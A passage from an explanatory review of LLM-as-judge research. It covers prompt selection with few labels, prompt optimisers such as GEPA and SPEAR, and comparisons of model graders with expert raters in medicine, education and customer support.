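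Some of those changes were probably random. Unlike Bellibatlu, Vaugrante and Hagendorff did not subtract a judge's disagreement with itself. Lowering the models' reasoning effort barely affected accuracy or leniency but altered 13.5% of verdicts on the hardest cases. If random variation is roughly that large, prompt detail has a fairly small additional effect on individual verdicts, although its effect on leniency is clear.

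A specialised task can be clear to people who know its standard. Ariely and the second rater agreed almost perfectly on the Israeli biology answers, using ten narrow yes-or-no criteria. The wording of a prompt probably matters less with narrow criteria than with an overall score from 1 to 5. But an answer that is clearly incomplete to a trained examiner may still be borderline for a model that has not learned the examiner's standard, so the model's verdicts may be unstable even when experts agree.

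Experts would also need to decide which wordings are equivalent. An examiner would treat "explains the role of energy" as a stricter requirement than "mentions energy", although a general reader may see little difference. A model that fails more answers under the stricter wording is therefore behaving correctly. A fair test of sensitivity to wording would use only wordings that the examiner accepts as the same standard, repeat each prompt to measure random variation, and report agreement with experts separately for each wording.

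One remedy is to average ratings from several models, which needs no expert labels and so would not count as tuning the prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged the ratings of three models, allowing the prompts and scales to differ as well, and reduced the average deviation from human ratings by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity. Averaging works best when the models make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. Bellibatlu cites a study by Guneet Kohli in which nine leading judges from seven model families together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

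## Studies that use labelled examples to choose or rewrite the prompt

If small changes to a prompt can alter a judge's verdicts, one remedy is to use expert labels to choose the best of several prompts or to guide software that rewrites one. Prompt selection and prompt optimisation can both produce good judges, but they often use hundreds of labels, so their results are weak evidence of what a model can do with a handful of examples.

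### The labels behind a chosen prompt

Perez and colleagues distinguished tuned from true few-shot learning because much published work had relied on large labelled sets to choose its prompts. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, is an extreme case. It has a high "zero-shot" score on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but Perez and colleagues noticed from its published code that its developers had tuned the prompts and label names on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures.

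They also describe a third category, multi-distribution few-shot learning, in which developers refine a method on other tasks. For example, a developer might refine a prompt on history essays and then use it for biology. That can still be a fair test of transfer, because nobody fitted the prompt to the biology teacher's verdicts.

### Choosing between prompts with five examples

Suppose a teacher has only five graded answers and wants to choose between two prompts. She can use leave-one-out cross-validation, as RAFT did with its 50 examples. For each prompt, she hides one grade at a time, uses the other four graded answers as demonstrations, and records the probability the model gives to the hidden grade. The probabilities here are invented.

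| Hidden answer | Prompt A: probability of her verdict | Prompt B: probability of her verdict | Loss, A | Loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 2.30 | 0.92 |
| **Average** | | | **0.70** | **0.56** |

Both prompts get four of the five right, so they tie on accuracy. Perez and colleagues avoided such ties by using the loss −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct label. The loss is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and rises steeply as the model becomes more confident in a wrong label. Prompt B wins with the lower average loss, but only because of the fifth answer. Without that answer, A would win with a loss of 0.30 to B's 0.47.

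Minimum description length uses the same loss but adds the examples one at a time. The model predicts the first verdict with no demonstrations, the second after seeing the first example, and so on up to the fifth. The name comes from data compression, where a verdict predicted with probability 1/2 takes one bit to record and one predicted with probability 1/4 takes two. The prompt with the lowest total loss therefore gives the shortest record of the teacher's verdicts. The reasoning is that a prompt can only compress her verdicts well if it captures something about how she grades. This method also takes less compute, because one pass through the model gives all five predictions, whereas cross-validation needs five. Since the order of the examples affects both methods, Perez and colleagues averaged over all 120 orders of five examples.

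### How well selection worked in 2021

The researchers tried both methods on nine models, ranging from 82 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. The main test was LAMA, in which a model completes factual statements such as "The birthplace of Dante was". It covers 41 kinds of fact, and they had about twelve candidate prompts for each.

The prompts that the two methods chose were on average 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best prompt, which the researchers identified from held-out examples. The methods closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation chose the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for random choice. The best prompt's lead is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers estimated each prompt's accuracy from about 120 test examples, and the highest of a dozen such estimates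 is usually partly due to chance.

The small average gain also came with a considerable risk. For models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, cross-validation beat a randomly chosen prompt only about 56% of the time. Across all sizes, selection had roughly a 27% chance of lowering accuracy by about 13%. With the largest GPT-3, the chosen prompt was 40% worse than average about one time in twenty. Favouring prompts with steadier cross-validation scores did not help, nor did using more computation. Even 40 labelled examples brought no consistent improvement, though Perez and colleagues had the resources to test this only on the smaller models.

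The results were similar on RTE, CB and WiC, which all involve comparing texts and so are closer to judgement tasks than completing facts is. Cross-validation often picked a worse-than-average prompt, even with only three or four to choose from. It also did poorly at choosing training settings. ADAPET, a method that fine-tunes a small model on 32 examples, averaged 77.2 on SuperGLUE with the best of 16 settings, 73.9 with a random one and 73.0 with the one that cross-validation chose.

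### Instruction-tuned models and small samples

None of these models had been through instruction tuning, and that training may have made a poor choice of prompt less harmful. In Hua and colleagues' tests of newer models, a template chosen at random would have done almost as well on average as the best one. But on specialised judgements, performance can still vary a great deal between prompts. For one hiring judge at LinkedIn, rewriting the prompt raised kappa from 0.035 to 0.76.

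Instruction tuning also cannot make a small sample a reliable guide to which prompt is better. Suppose one prompt would agree with a teacher on 85% of all answers and another on 80%. If the prompts make independent errors and a coin toss settles any tie, a teacher who compares them on five graded answers will choose the better prompt about 58% of the time. This rises to about 72% with 40 answers and about 91% with 200. Prompts for the same model tend to make some of the same errors, which makes the better one easier to identify than these figures suggest, but with five examples the choice is still mostly a guess.

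### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Prompt optimisers need more labels because they write new prompts as well as choosing between them. A widely used one is GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), which Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025.

In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) used GEPA to build a judge of errors in medical transcripts. The judge compares what a patient said with what speech-recognition software wrote, and rates the effect of the difference on a clinician's understanding as none, minimal or significant. In one case, a doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient answered "Not throat", but the software wrote "not so". Few words were wrong, but the clinicians rated the error significant because the transcript no longer ruled out a dangerous symptom.

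GEPA repeats the following steps:

1. It runs the current prompt on a small batch of training cases, in this study three at a time.
2. For each wrong verdict, it produces written feedback on what kind of error the judge made and how serious it was.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the failed cases and the feedback, and writes several new prompts.
4. GEPA scores the new prompts on a separate validation set.
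5. It keeps a varied group of strong prompts and starts again from one of them.

The "Pareto" in GEPA's name refers to how it selects prompts. It keeps a prompt unless another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. If one prompt is best at catching missed symptoms and another at ignoring harmless slips, GEPA keeps both, and a later rewrite may combine their strengths.

Ellis and colleagues also designed the score to reflect the clinicians' priorities. The judge gained 1.5 points for correctly identifying a significant error and lost 1.2 for classifying one as harmless. It received a little partial credit when it confused neighbouring categories.

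The procedure used 218 labelled cases for training, 30 for validation and another 50 for the final test. Two ophthalmologists labelled every case and then met to settle their disagreements. Some of their decisions seem to have gone into the final prompt as written rules. For example, the prompt treats the loss of a patient's answer about future surgery on the other eye as minor, and the loss of a remark linking symptoms to a family history of migraine as significant.

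On the 50 test cases, the judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the clinicians:

| | Agreement with the settled labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician A | 94% | 0.89 |
| LLM judge | 90% | 0.82 |
| Clinician B | 80% | 0.57 |

The clinicians had an advantage here because they had settled the labels themselves. In direct comparisons, the judge's kappa was 0.71 with clinician A and 0.50 with clinician B, while the clinicians' kappa with each other was 0.51. The judge therefore meets the standard of agreeing with experts about as well as they agree with each other, but with 248 labels this is not few-shot transfer. The kappa of 0.82 is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.93. The cases came from only 42 conversations, so many test cases probably shared a conversation with training cases.

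Ellis and colleagues do not report a score for the judge before optimisation, so GEPA's contribution is unknown. They gave the finished prompt to ten other models, whose kappas ranged from 0.14 to 0.65, compared with an average of 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Pro over five runs. GEPA had fitted the prompt to Gemini's mistakes, so ranking the models by these scores would be unfair. The results suggest that a hospital should test an optimised prompt again before switching to another model.

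### Prompts fitted to small samples

In *SPEAR*, Lu, Feng and colleagues at LinkedIn (2026) describe an optimiser that can write and run code to analyse a judge's errors. It can, for example, count which labels the judge confuses most often and then rewrite their definitions. One set of judges checks whether a hiring assistant has correctly extracted details from a recruiter's description of a job. Three annotators labelled each case and an expert made the final decision. SPEAR had 94 cases to analyse and 130 for choosing between prompts.

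The table compares the kappa scores of SPEAR and GEPA. The third column gives the average of seven runs on the 130 validation cases. The optimisers had used these cases to choose their prompts, so the scores are probably too high. The last two columns show how one finished prompt per method scored on each half of the same 130 cases.

| What the judge checks | Optimiser | All 130 cases | First half | Second half |
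|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job location | SPEAR | 0.483 | 0.845 | 0.594 |
| | GEPA | 0.260 | 0.456 | 0.173 |
| Type of employment | SPEAR | 0.562 | 0.820 | 0.377 |
| | GEPA | 0.461 | 0.480 | 0.691 |
| Unsound inferences | SPEAR | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.979 |
| | GEPA | 0.873 | 0.808 | 0.947 |

On the type of employment, SPEAR's prompt led by 0.34 on the first half and trailed by 0.31 on the second. A team with only the first 65 cases would have chosen the prompt that did much worse on the other 65. Lu and colleagues attribute this mostly to the small number of cases, which is plausible because GEPA's score moved in the opposite direction. Perez and colleagues described the same difficulty, which appears here with a modern instruction-tuned model (GPT-4o) and far more than five labels.

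A cleaner test suggests that prompt optimisation can improve performance on new cases. On about 231 held-out queries from Banking77, the source of RAFT's bank-query task, SPEAR raised kappa from 0.791 to 0.927 and GEPA raised it to 0.816. The ranges over three runs did not overlap.

Other gains had little to do with judgement. SPEAR averaged 93.8% on seven reasoning tasks, compared with 62.8% for GEPA, but on three of them the starting prompt asked for answers in a format the scoring program could not recognise. On the other four, SPEAR led by only 3.3 points.

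Lu and colleagues do not compare a rewritten prompt with a few well-chosen demonstrations. They say their judge prompts cannot include demonstrations without leaking the labels of the cases being scored. This reason seems weak, because they could have drawn demonstrations from the 94 training cases. They also instruct SPEAR to illustrate each rule with examples from real errors, so some labelled cases probably enter the prompt anyway.

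Hand-tuned prompts can fail on new cases too. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, needed a judge to rate from 1 to 5 how faithfully a generated text expressed the input facts. They labelled 540 texts and repeatedly revised the prompt to bring DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview's ratings closer to their own. They then stopped changing the prompt, labelled 108 new texts and tried it with other models. They measured agreement between the judge's ratings and their own using quadratic weighted kappa.

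| Judge | 540 texts used for tuning | 108 new texts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.776 | 0.755 |

Kochelka and colleagues suspect that the prompt was overfitted to the texts used for tuning. But the same prompt still worked on new texts with every other model. The revisions may have corrected DeepSeek's mistakes on the 540 tuning texts without correcting the tendencies that caused them.

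The choice of judge affected the study's main result. The researchers wanted to know whether models were less faithful when expressing deliberately false facts. DeepSeek rated texts based on false facts 0.177 points lower than texts based on true facts, while Kimi rated them only 0.049 points lower. DeepSeek had been within one point of the human rating 81% of the time on the tuning texts, which did not indicate that it would exaggerate the effect more than threefold.

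### Demonstrations for a drug-discovery judge

Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, report a test that is closer to few-shot learning. They built a judge for ChatInvent, an assistant at the drug company AstraZeneca that proposes molecules and plans how to make them. Five researchers in AI for chemistry rated 30 of its responses for completeness, relevance, clarity and whether the assistant stayed within its intended scope. The optimiser took demonstrations from 20 of the rated responses and left the instructions unchanged. The final prompt contains eight demonstrations.

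On the other ten responses, alignment with the experts' majority vote rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Scores can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the judge gets full credit for matching the experts' score and half credit for being half a point away. Ten responses with four scores each make 40 scores, so the total credit rose from 32 to 34.5. Five scores that each moved half a point closer to the experts' could produce the whole gain.

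Those ten responses had also influenced the choice of judge, because Granqvist and colleagues picked Gemini 3.1 Pro from four models for its agreement with the experts on all 30 responses. For relevance and clarity, the majority vote was never a failing score, so a judge could do well just by giving passing scores.

Completeness is the most informative of the four criteria because it is the only one on which the experts agreed well. Their Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.63 for completeness and between 0.12 and 0.27 for the others. Before optimisation, the judge was stricter than the experts on completeness in seven of the 30 cases. In four of these, it withheld full marks because a table lacked one column, although in two of the four an expert had noticed the same omission and still called the response complete. The judge was following the written criteria,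 while the experts seem to have considered whether the response was useful in practice. With demonstrations, the seven disagreements fell to five, but this count appears to include responses that were used as demonstrations.

### Agreement among judges

Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, used GEPA on judges that check an AI agent's conversations with customers at Nubank, a digital bank. Three operations analysts labelled each conversation and explained their decisions, and GEPA used the explanations as feedback. The judges ran on GPT-4.1-mini. The last three columns give their percentage accuracy on the held-out 30% of cases.

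| What the judge checks | Labels used to optimise | Always the commoner label | Starting prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | about 622 | 51.1 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Verification of customer input | 63 | 77.8 | 68.9 | 88.9 |
| Use of card delivery data | about 571 | 56.6 | 58.1 | 73.0 |
| Concise responses | about 172 | 51.1 | 74.0 | 76.9 |

The optimised prompt did better in every row, but the second row is based on only 27 test cases. An accuracy of 88.9% means 24 correct answers, just three more than a program would get by always giving the more common label.

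Gupta and colleagues also compared the verdicts of seven OpenAI models on failures to reissue a card. With the starting prompt, most pairs of models agreed little more than they would by chance. After optimisation, the kappa between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini rose from zero to 0.745, and the kappa between GPT-5 and o3 reached 0.950. They attribute the initial zero to GPT-4.1-mini giving every case the same label. This is hard to reconcile with the model's 77.8% accuracy in the table, since a judge that did so would score about 51%.

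High agreement among the models shows that they interpret the prompt in the same way, but that interpretation may be wrong. Suppose an optimiser added the rule "fail any answer shorter than twenty words" to the biology prompt. The models could apply it almost identically, with a kappa near 1, and all fail short answers that contained every step of the explanation. Only a comparison with the teacher's verdicts would reveal the mistake. At Nubank, the better evidence is the rise in accuracy against the analysts' labels. With two almost equally common labels, 82% accuracy corresponds to a kappa of about 0.64, which is good but well below the 0.950 between GPT-5 and o3.

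The bank also found that versions of its agent in which the judges found fewer failures tended to get better customer ratings. This suggests that the judges measured something useful. But the later versions had also gained new abilities, such as reissuing a card without human help, which could have both reduced failures and raised ratings.

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared how closely LLM judges agree with each other and with people. Five models and three people rated 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters, which is 1 when their scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

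| What the raters assess | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer meets checkable requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Whether the language is acceptable | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Whether the answer contains invented content | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

On the last two questions, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did. Their agreement with people, however, was only 58% and 66% as high as the agreement between people, compared with 88% where the requirements were checkable. The judges evidently shared a standard that the human raters did not. Averaging several judges did not solve the problem, because the average moved towards the judges' shared opinion.

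Demonstrations helped only slightly in a related test on medical advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Three open models used very little of the rating scale without demonstrations. Adding demonstrations roughly doubled the spread of their scores but raised their average correlation with human ratings from 0.081 to just 0.122.

Mukherjee and colleagues also point out that comparing judges with the average of several raters can unfairly make them seem better than people, because an average is less noisy than one rater and so easier to agree with. When they compared judges with the average of all three people on the checkable requirements, the correlation rose from 0.418 to 0.519, higher than the 0.474 between individual people. The drug-discovery study has the same problem, as its researchers acknowledge. Its judge agreed better with the experts' majority vote than pairs of experts agreed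 with each other, but this does not mean that it was better than an expert.

### Revising a codebook with and without expert labels

Improving a model's instructions would be much cheaper if the model could do it without new expert labels. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on transcripts of mathematics tutoring. Two education researchers had written a codebook with 29 labels for what a tutor might be doing, plus "none". Six models applied its first version to 6,595 unlabelled utterances, and the researchers looked for the ones on which the models disagreed most.

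They measured disagreement by entropy, scaled so that it is 0 when all six models choose the same label and 1 when each chooses a different one. An even split between two labels scores 0.39. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol revise the codebook with different kinds of help from the experts, and tested each version on 4,032 other utterances that the experts had labelled. For methods with several versions, the table gives the result of the best one.

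| How the codebook changed | Time from each expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First version, unchanged | none | 53.4% |
| The model revised it alone | none | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the model's revisions | 0.9 hours | 53.7% |
| Experts answered the model's questions about difficult distinctions | 3.0 hours | 60.5% |
| Experts labelled 120 disputed utterances and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
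| Experts revised it themselves | six months of meetings | 57.8% |

Without the experts, the model could identify where the codebook was unclear but not how the experts would clarify it. Two automatic prompt optimisers that ran without expert labels did worse than the unchanged codebook. Having experts edit the model's suggestions also helped little, perhaps because a plausible definition is easy to approve without a specific case to test it on.

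The 120 labels with reasons raised accuracy by 11.5 points, although GEPA used more than twice as many labels for the medical transcripts. The choice of cases may help explain this. As in the Bayesian example of strict and lenient grading, a label is most informative when the possible standards would give the case different labels, and looking for disagreement between models is an easy way to find such cases.

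Some of the gain may come from practice, because both experts labelled the disputed utterances last, after they had edited revisions and answered questions. They also knew the project well, and three hours of a newcomer's work might help less. He and colleagues note that the methods differed in the labels they covered and the effort they required, so the study compares whole procedures and cannot isolate the effect of labelling cases. Even with the best codebook, the models' labels differed from the experts' recorded label on more than a third of the utterances.

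## Comparisons with expert raters in education, medicine and law

The Israeli biology study tests few-shot transfer unusually directly because it compares the models with both a second expert and classifiers trained on expert labels. Several studies of essay grading and medical advice have only one person's judgement of each case, so their results are harder to interpret.

### Biology answers, criterion by criterion

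Gurin Schleifer and colleagues treated Moriah Ariely's scores as correct and measured how far other raters' scores differed from them on 304 answers, two from each of the 152 test pupils. A second expert had worked with the rubric a few years earlier and went over it briefly with Ariely before starting. GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each received ten demonstrations per criterion. Each model judged every criterion three times, and the majority verdict counted.

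The study used the Manhattan distance, which here is the number of criteria, out of ten, on which a rater's verdict differs from Ariely's. Let *a* stand for her verdicts and *b* for the other rater's, with 1 for a criterion the answer meets and 0 for one it does not:

distance = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |a₁₀ − b₁₀|

Suppose Ariely credits an answer with criteria 1, 2, 3 and 7, and a model credits it with 1, 2, 7 and 9. Both totals are four, so comparing them would miss the raters' disagreements on criteria 3 and 9. The distance is two because it includes both disagreements.

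The table shows the average distance for answers of different quality, measured by how many criteria Ariely thought they met. It leaves out the odd-numbered levels, but the averages cover all eleven levels and weight them equally.

| Question and criteria met | Second expert | Trained classifiers | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, two demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Carbon monoxide:** 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
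| 2 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 1.32 | 0.64 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.27 | 1.33 | 2.25 | 2.17 | 3.17 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 1.61 | 2.96 | 2.43 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| **Average** | **0.20** | **0.79** | **0.91** | **1.66** | **1.40** | **1.89** |
| **Anaemia:** 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 5.57 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 5.14 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 2.29 |
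| 4 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 4.25 | 2.50 | 2.62 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.29 | 4.06 | 2.61 | 2.78 | 3.28 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 1.23 | 2.70 | 1.32 | 1.82 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1.18 | 2.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.29** | **0.88** | **3.86** | **1.42** | **1.38** | **2.01** |

The second expert agreed with Ariely most closely, followed by the trained classifiers and then the few-shot models. GPT-4o with ten demonstrations disagreed with Ariely on about 1.4 criteria per answer, five to seven times as many as the second expert. GPT-5.2, a newer and more expensive model, was no better. Few-shot grading did not transfer to this task, if transfer means agreeing with experts nearly as well as they agree with each other.

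The models erred mostly on partly correct answers. GPT-5.2 got almost three verdicts wrong per answer on carbon monoxide answers that met six criteria, but hardly any on those that met all ten. On fully correct answers, the GPT models did better than the trained classifiers. The classifiers also did worse in the middle of the scale, though their average distance never exceeded 1.5. The second expert was not clearly worse at any point on the scale.

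The same criterion must be harder for GPT-4o to judge when an answer is partly right, because fixed error rates for each criterion can't explain its weakness on such answers. On the anaemia question, it wrongly credited an average of 0.29 criteria on answers that met none, and it missed none on answers that met all ten. At those error rates, it would have averaged at most 0.29 wrong verdicts on mixed answers, but it averaged 2.78 on answers that met six criteria. This is probably because partly right answers contain more vague or half-finished statements. For example, an answer that says the muscles "can't work properly" might or might not refer to energy production, whereas an answer about coughing clearly doesn't.

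Errors at the two ends of the scale also indicate whether a model is lenient, because an answer that meets no criteria can only be given too much credit and one that meets all ten can only be given too little. On the carbon monoxide question, GPT-5.2 credited the weakest answers with 1.10 criteria they had not met and withheld only 0.09 from the best, which suggests leniency. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues did not report the direction of errors in the middle of the scale, where a teacher would most need to know it.

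Claude was the best few-shot model on the carbon monoxide question and by far the worst on the anaemia question, although the two share a rubric. It credited the weakest anaemia answers with 5.57 criteria they did not meet, which is worse than tossing a coin for each criterion. This is difficult to explain, but the prompts, which were written for another model, may not have suited Claude, or its answers may have been processed incorrectly. A school that tested Claude only on the carbon monoxide question would not have found the problem.

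### What the biology study shows about untuned prompts

GPT-4o was given prompts that Ariely and other researchers had developed in earlier work. This gave it an advantage over a model given a teacher's first attempt at a prompt, but it still fell well short of the second expert. This strengthens the negative result, because an untuned prompt would probably have done no better.

The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 is less conclusive because nobody had tuned the prompts for GPT-5.2 or Claude. GPT-5.2 might have done better with instructions written for it, so the study is only weak evidence that newer models are no better at grading. It is good evidence that a newer model will not automatically grade better when a school reuses a prompt that worked reasonably well with an older one.

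The selection of demonstrations could also be improved. They were chosen at random, so many of the five negative examples for each criterion may have been uninformative answers that did not mention the topic. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues suggest testing prompts with more answers of middling quality.

They also suggest letting a model grade the very good and very bad answers and sending the rest to a teacher. This is sensible, but the table does not show that it would work, because it sorts answers by Ariely's score and a school would have to sort them by the model's. If a lenient model gave full marks to an answer that deserved seven, no teacher would check it. To test the idea, researchers would need to report how often Ariely agreed when the model gave a very high or very low score.

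The comparison is also affected by Ariely's dual role, since she supplied both most of the training labels and the scores that counted as correct. The classifiers were therefore judged against the person they had learned to imitate. A classifier trained on only one expert's labels might learn her personal habits along with the shared standard. That risk seems small here because the second expert agreed with her so closely, but many other studies have no way to check for it.

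### Essays scored by prompted and trained models

An essay score usually combines many qualities, such as argument, structure and grammar, in a single number. Researchers most often measure agreement on these scores with quadratic weighted kappa. The table gives results for three collections of essays. These results cannot be reliably compared across collections, because the collections differ in their scoring scales and in their mix of good and bad essays.

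| Essays | Scorer | Expert-scored essays used | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **American school essays (ASAP)** | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, simple prompt | none | 0.430 |
| | Qwen3.7-Max, simple prompt | none | 0.446 |
| | GPT-4, few-shot | a few | 0.474 |
| | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | thousands | 0.789 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B, reinforcement learning | thousands | 0.803 |
| **English-language test (TOEFL)** | GPT-3, zero-shot | none | 0.388 |
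| | LLM with the official rubric | none | 0.58 |
| | LLM with a rewritten rubric | 200 | 0.64 |
| | Gemma-3-27B, fine-tuned | 480 | 0.702 |
| **Austrian school-leaving exams** | Llama-3.3-70B with the official rubric | none | 0.29 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B, few-shot | three to five per text type | 0.43 |

The ASAP figures come from *Beyond Score Prediction* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used 12,978 essays on eight questions. The paper cites Uto's estimate that human-level agreement on these essays is about 0.805. Its own trained model reached 0.803, while recent large models with simple prompts scored little more than half that.

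The trained model's success shows that the human scores are consistent enough to predict, so the prompted models' weaker results need another explanation. A fairly small model can learn the scoring standard from thousands of examples, but the prompted models evidently had not already learned it. However, Jin and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same eight questions, so the result does not show that it could grade answers to a new question.

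The prompted models had difficulty partly because they graded too harshly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max both gave scores that were too low on average. When Jin and colleagues asked them to explain why an essay should not get the next score down, Qwen's kappa rose to 0.506 and DeepSeek's to 0.471. This resembles the cutoff problem in sentiment tests. But even these kappas were far below those of the trained models, so harshness cannot fully explain the gap. Results also varied greatly by question. With the simple prompt, DeepSeek's kappa was 0.165 on one question and 0.638 on another.

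### Right scores with worse feedback

Jin and colleagues trained their model by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs instead of supplying the correct text to imitate. For each essay, the model wrote eight responses, each with feedback followed by a score. The training program then made the better-rewarded responses more likely. The reward for the score was:

reward = −|human score − model's score| / (0.1 × range of the scale)

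On a scale from 0 to 4, the penalty for a one-point error is therefore 1 / (0.1 × 4) = 2.5. In some training steps, the model could also receive a reward of up to 1 for its feedback. An LLM judge checked the feedback against a list of yes-or-no requirements, such as whether it cited evidence from the essay and described that evidence accurately.

A version rewarded only for its scores agreed with human graders almost as well as the full version did, with a kappa of 0.802. But its feedback got much worse during training and met only 45% of the requirements, compared with 68% for the full version. Human evaluators who compared feedback on 240 essays preferred the full version's 96% of the time. They were algorithm engineers, not teachers, so their preference is limited evidence of teaching value. Still, the results are good evidence that a model can match experts' scores without giving sound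 reasons for them.

In *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025) tried to make the reasons for a grade part of its calculation. Their system, AnalyticScore, grades short answers in three steps. A language model first reads ungraded answers and lists up to 15 claims that pupils make. It then labels each answer 2, 1 or 0 for each claim, depending on whether the answer states it fully, partly or not at all. Finally, a simple statistical model, trained on human scores, gives each label a weight and converts the total into a grade. On ten questions, its kappa was on average within 0.06 of that of the best less transparent system.

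This design uses expert labels only in the last step, to decide how much weight each claim gets. The language model's labels agreed well with those of human annotators doing the same task, with weighted kappas of 0.72 to 0.90 across subject areas. If the language model consistently labels a certain claim too generously, the trained weights can partly correct for that, whereas the few-shot graders in the biology study had no such correction.

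### TOEFL essays on unfamiliar questions

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested whether a Gemma model fine-tuned on 480 essays about two questions could also score essays on new questions. The test set contained 12,100 essays on eight other questions, written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. At least two trained raters had scored each essay, but the public data give only the final band (low, medium or high), so readers cannot calculate how well the raters agreed.

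The model chose the correct band for 77.8% of essays, compared with 54.3% for always answering "medium". Its kappa was 0.702 overall and ranged from 0.677 to 0.730 across the eight questions. It did no better on the two questions that resembled its training topics, so it had apparently learned something about English essays in general.

However, the model's agreement with the human raters varied with the writer's language. Of the essays that the human raters placed in the high band, the model also rated 85.6% of those by German speakers as high, but only 51.6% of those by Japanese speakers. In the low band, it moved about half of the essays by speakers of European languages up to medium, compared with about a third of those by speakers of East Asian languages. The number of training essays from each language group did not explain the pattern.

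Gayed offers two explanations, but there isn't enough data to tell which is right. German speakers in the high band may write better than Japanese speakers in the same band, because each band covers a range of scores. Or the model may be responding to features of style or typical errors that the rubric does not count. A second set of detailed human scores would help decide between them. Either could be true even if the overall kappa is good.

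Without training, models did less well on the same collection. Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, had models rewrite a scoring rubric based on where their scores differed from human scores. A rubric that began as a single sentence asking for a score from 1 to 6 reached a kappa of 0.64 on TOEFL essays after rewriting, compared with 0.58 for the official rubric. On one ASAP question the difference was larger, at 0.48 compared with 0.26. The rewriting used 200 scored essays, so it is a form of prompt optimisation, and the results are weak evidence about untuned prompts. They suggest that a rubric written for trained examiners leaves out instructions a model needs.

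### Austrian school-leaving exams

*Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (Kubesch, Huber and Havas, 2026) used 101 real exams graded from 1 (best) to 5 (fail) under a national rubric. Each exam contains two texts, such as a literary interpretation and a letter to the editor. Of the four open models tested, Mixtral gave nearly everything a 3, and DeepSeek-R1 never gave a grade better than 3. Only Llama-3.3-70B always returned a readable result, so the researchers used it for the remaining tests.

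With the rubric alone, Llama matched the human grader's overall grade on 20.8% of exams, close to the 20% expected from random guessing among five grades. In the few-shot version, the model graded sample essays one at a time, seeing the correct grade after each, and then graded the exam. This led it to use the full range of grades, including 1, which it had never given before. The best version tested on all 101 exams raised kappa from 0.29 to 0.43, but it still matched the human grade on only 24.8% of exams.

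Even this improvement involved some tuning. Kubesch and colleagues used three sample essays for one part of the exam and five for the other because earlier runs had produced better results with those numbers. The study's two highest overall figures, a kappa of 0.48 and an accuracy of 32.8%, came from other prompts. The published percentages imply that the researchers calculated these two figures on only 78 and 58 of the exams, so they are not comparable with the rest.

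Only one person graded each exam, so we can't tell how close a kappa of 0.43 is to the agreement between two teachers. The models also worked from scanned text with recognition errors, which they sometimes counted as the pupil's mistakes. Still, their grades were no better than rough guesses. The models were small by current standards, so the study is weak evidence of what the best models could do.

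### Replacing one of several graders

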